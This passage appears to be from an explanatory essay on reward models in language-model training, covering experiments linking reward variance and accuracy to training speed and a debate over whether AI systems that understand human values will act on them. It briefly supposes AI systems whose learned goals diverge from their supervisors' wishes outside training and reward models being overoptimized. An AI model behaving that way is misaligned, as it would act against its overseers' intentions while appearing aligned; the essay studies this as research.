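They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the average variance to the power of $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. In a simplified setting where every response has its own adjustable parameter, they also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model gives a high score to a single good response and may rank nearly all the others wrongly.

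The researchers put all their reward models on the same scale, because multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance without improving the reward model. On a shared scale, a low variance means that a reward model uses most of its range to separate responses the language model rarely writes.

For the main experiment, they used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They trained five reward models on its labels, using different mixtures of responses from UltraFeedback and from the 2.8-billion-parameter language model they were about to train. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold scores without changing the ranking. The table shows four of these six and the gold reward model.

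| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the language model's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold ranking with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

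The perfectly accurate reward model with the smaller gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the trained reward models worked better than the gold reward model. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, 0.94.

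The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy does harm. They come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, and the researchers note that the relationship can differ for other sets. Among four public reward models they tried, the one with the highest variance raised its own score the most but was too inaccurate to bring the largest gain in true reward. The best reward model also depended on the language model.

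A defender of the simple-values argument can reply that these results concern speed. With longer training, the less accurate reward models stop helping sooner, and the true reward may then fall through overoptimization. Training with accurate ones usually reaches a given true reward with less change to the language model. If a developer only uses the reward model to pick the best of several responses, a perfectly accurate one is always optimal, whatever the gaps between its scores. This reply is sound, but it applies to accuracy on the responses the language model itself writes. In these experiments, reward models that did well on UltraFeedback but poorly on the language model's own responses worked poorly for training and tended to cause overoptimization.

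### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Critics of Pope and Belrose mostly accept that AI systems will understand human values. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that nobody disputed this, and that the hard part is making an AI system care about those values. He expects a system to care about things that match human wishes during training but differ from them once the system is more capable or in a new situation. He imagines an AI trained to think exactly like the mathematician John von Neumann. It might use that style of thinking to notice that it isn't human, and then ask what its own motives are.

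Pope replied that Soares had misread the argument. Pope and Belrose had claimed that values are easy for a network both to learn and to connect to its decisions, and that a system would therefore become aligned before it became capable enough to destroy civilization.

Reward-model experiments provide little evidence about which of them is right. A reward model only produces scores, so its learning curve shows how fast a network can learn to predict choices, not what a language model trained on those scores will do in situations unlike its training. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that a preference for simple solutions helps capable behavior carry over to new situations more than it helps aligned behavior. On this account, a system could understand perfectly what its supervisors want and still behave differently outside training.

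There is some evidence that a small amount of training changes a model only shallowly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites recent findings that language models tend to revert to behavior learned in pretraining when developers train them further. Christian and colleagues found that a reward model's inherited leanings persisted through training on tens of thousands of comparisons. If pretraining supplies most of a model's values, as Millidge argues, it also supplies the unwanted ones, and the few comparisons needed for good accuracy may not be enough to remove them.

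### What the noise explanation must prove

Weaknesses in the simple-values argument don't establish the rival explanation, that there is little more to learn from noisy labels. Defenders of that explanation would need to show that the reward models' remaining mistakes fall mainly on pairs where people are nearly evenly split, and that asking the same annotators better questions wouldn't help. DeepMind's simulation is evidence that better questions can help, since well-chosen comparisons and fresh responses yielded far more from an equally noisy annotator. Defenders would also have to explain why learning slows down even when the labels contain no noise.

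Even if a reward model had learned all it could from its labels, that wouldn't show that human values are complex, because noise hides simple preferences as well as complex ones. To show that they are complex, researchers would have to find pairs that large panels of well-informed people reliably agree on but that reward models still get wrong after training on many clean labels. They would then have to rule out simpler causes, such as the network being unable to follow a proof or check facts that the panel relied on.
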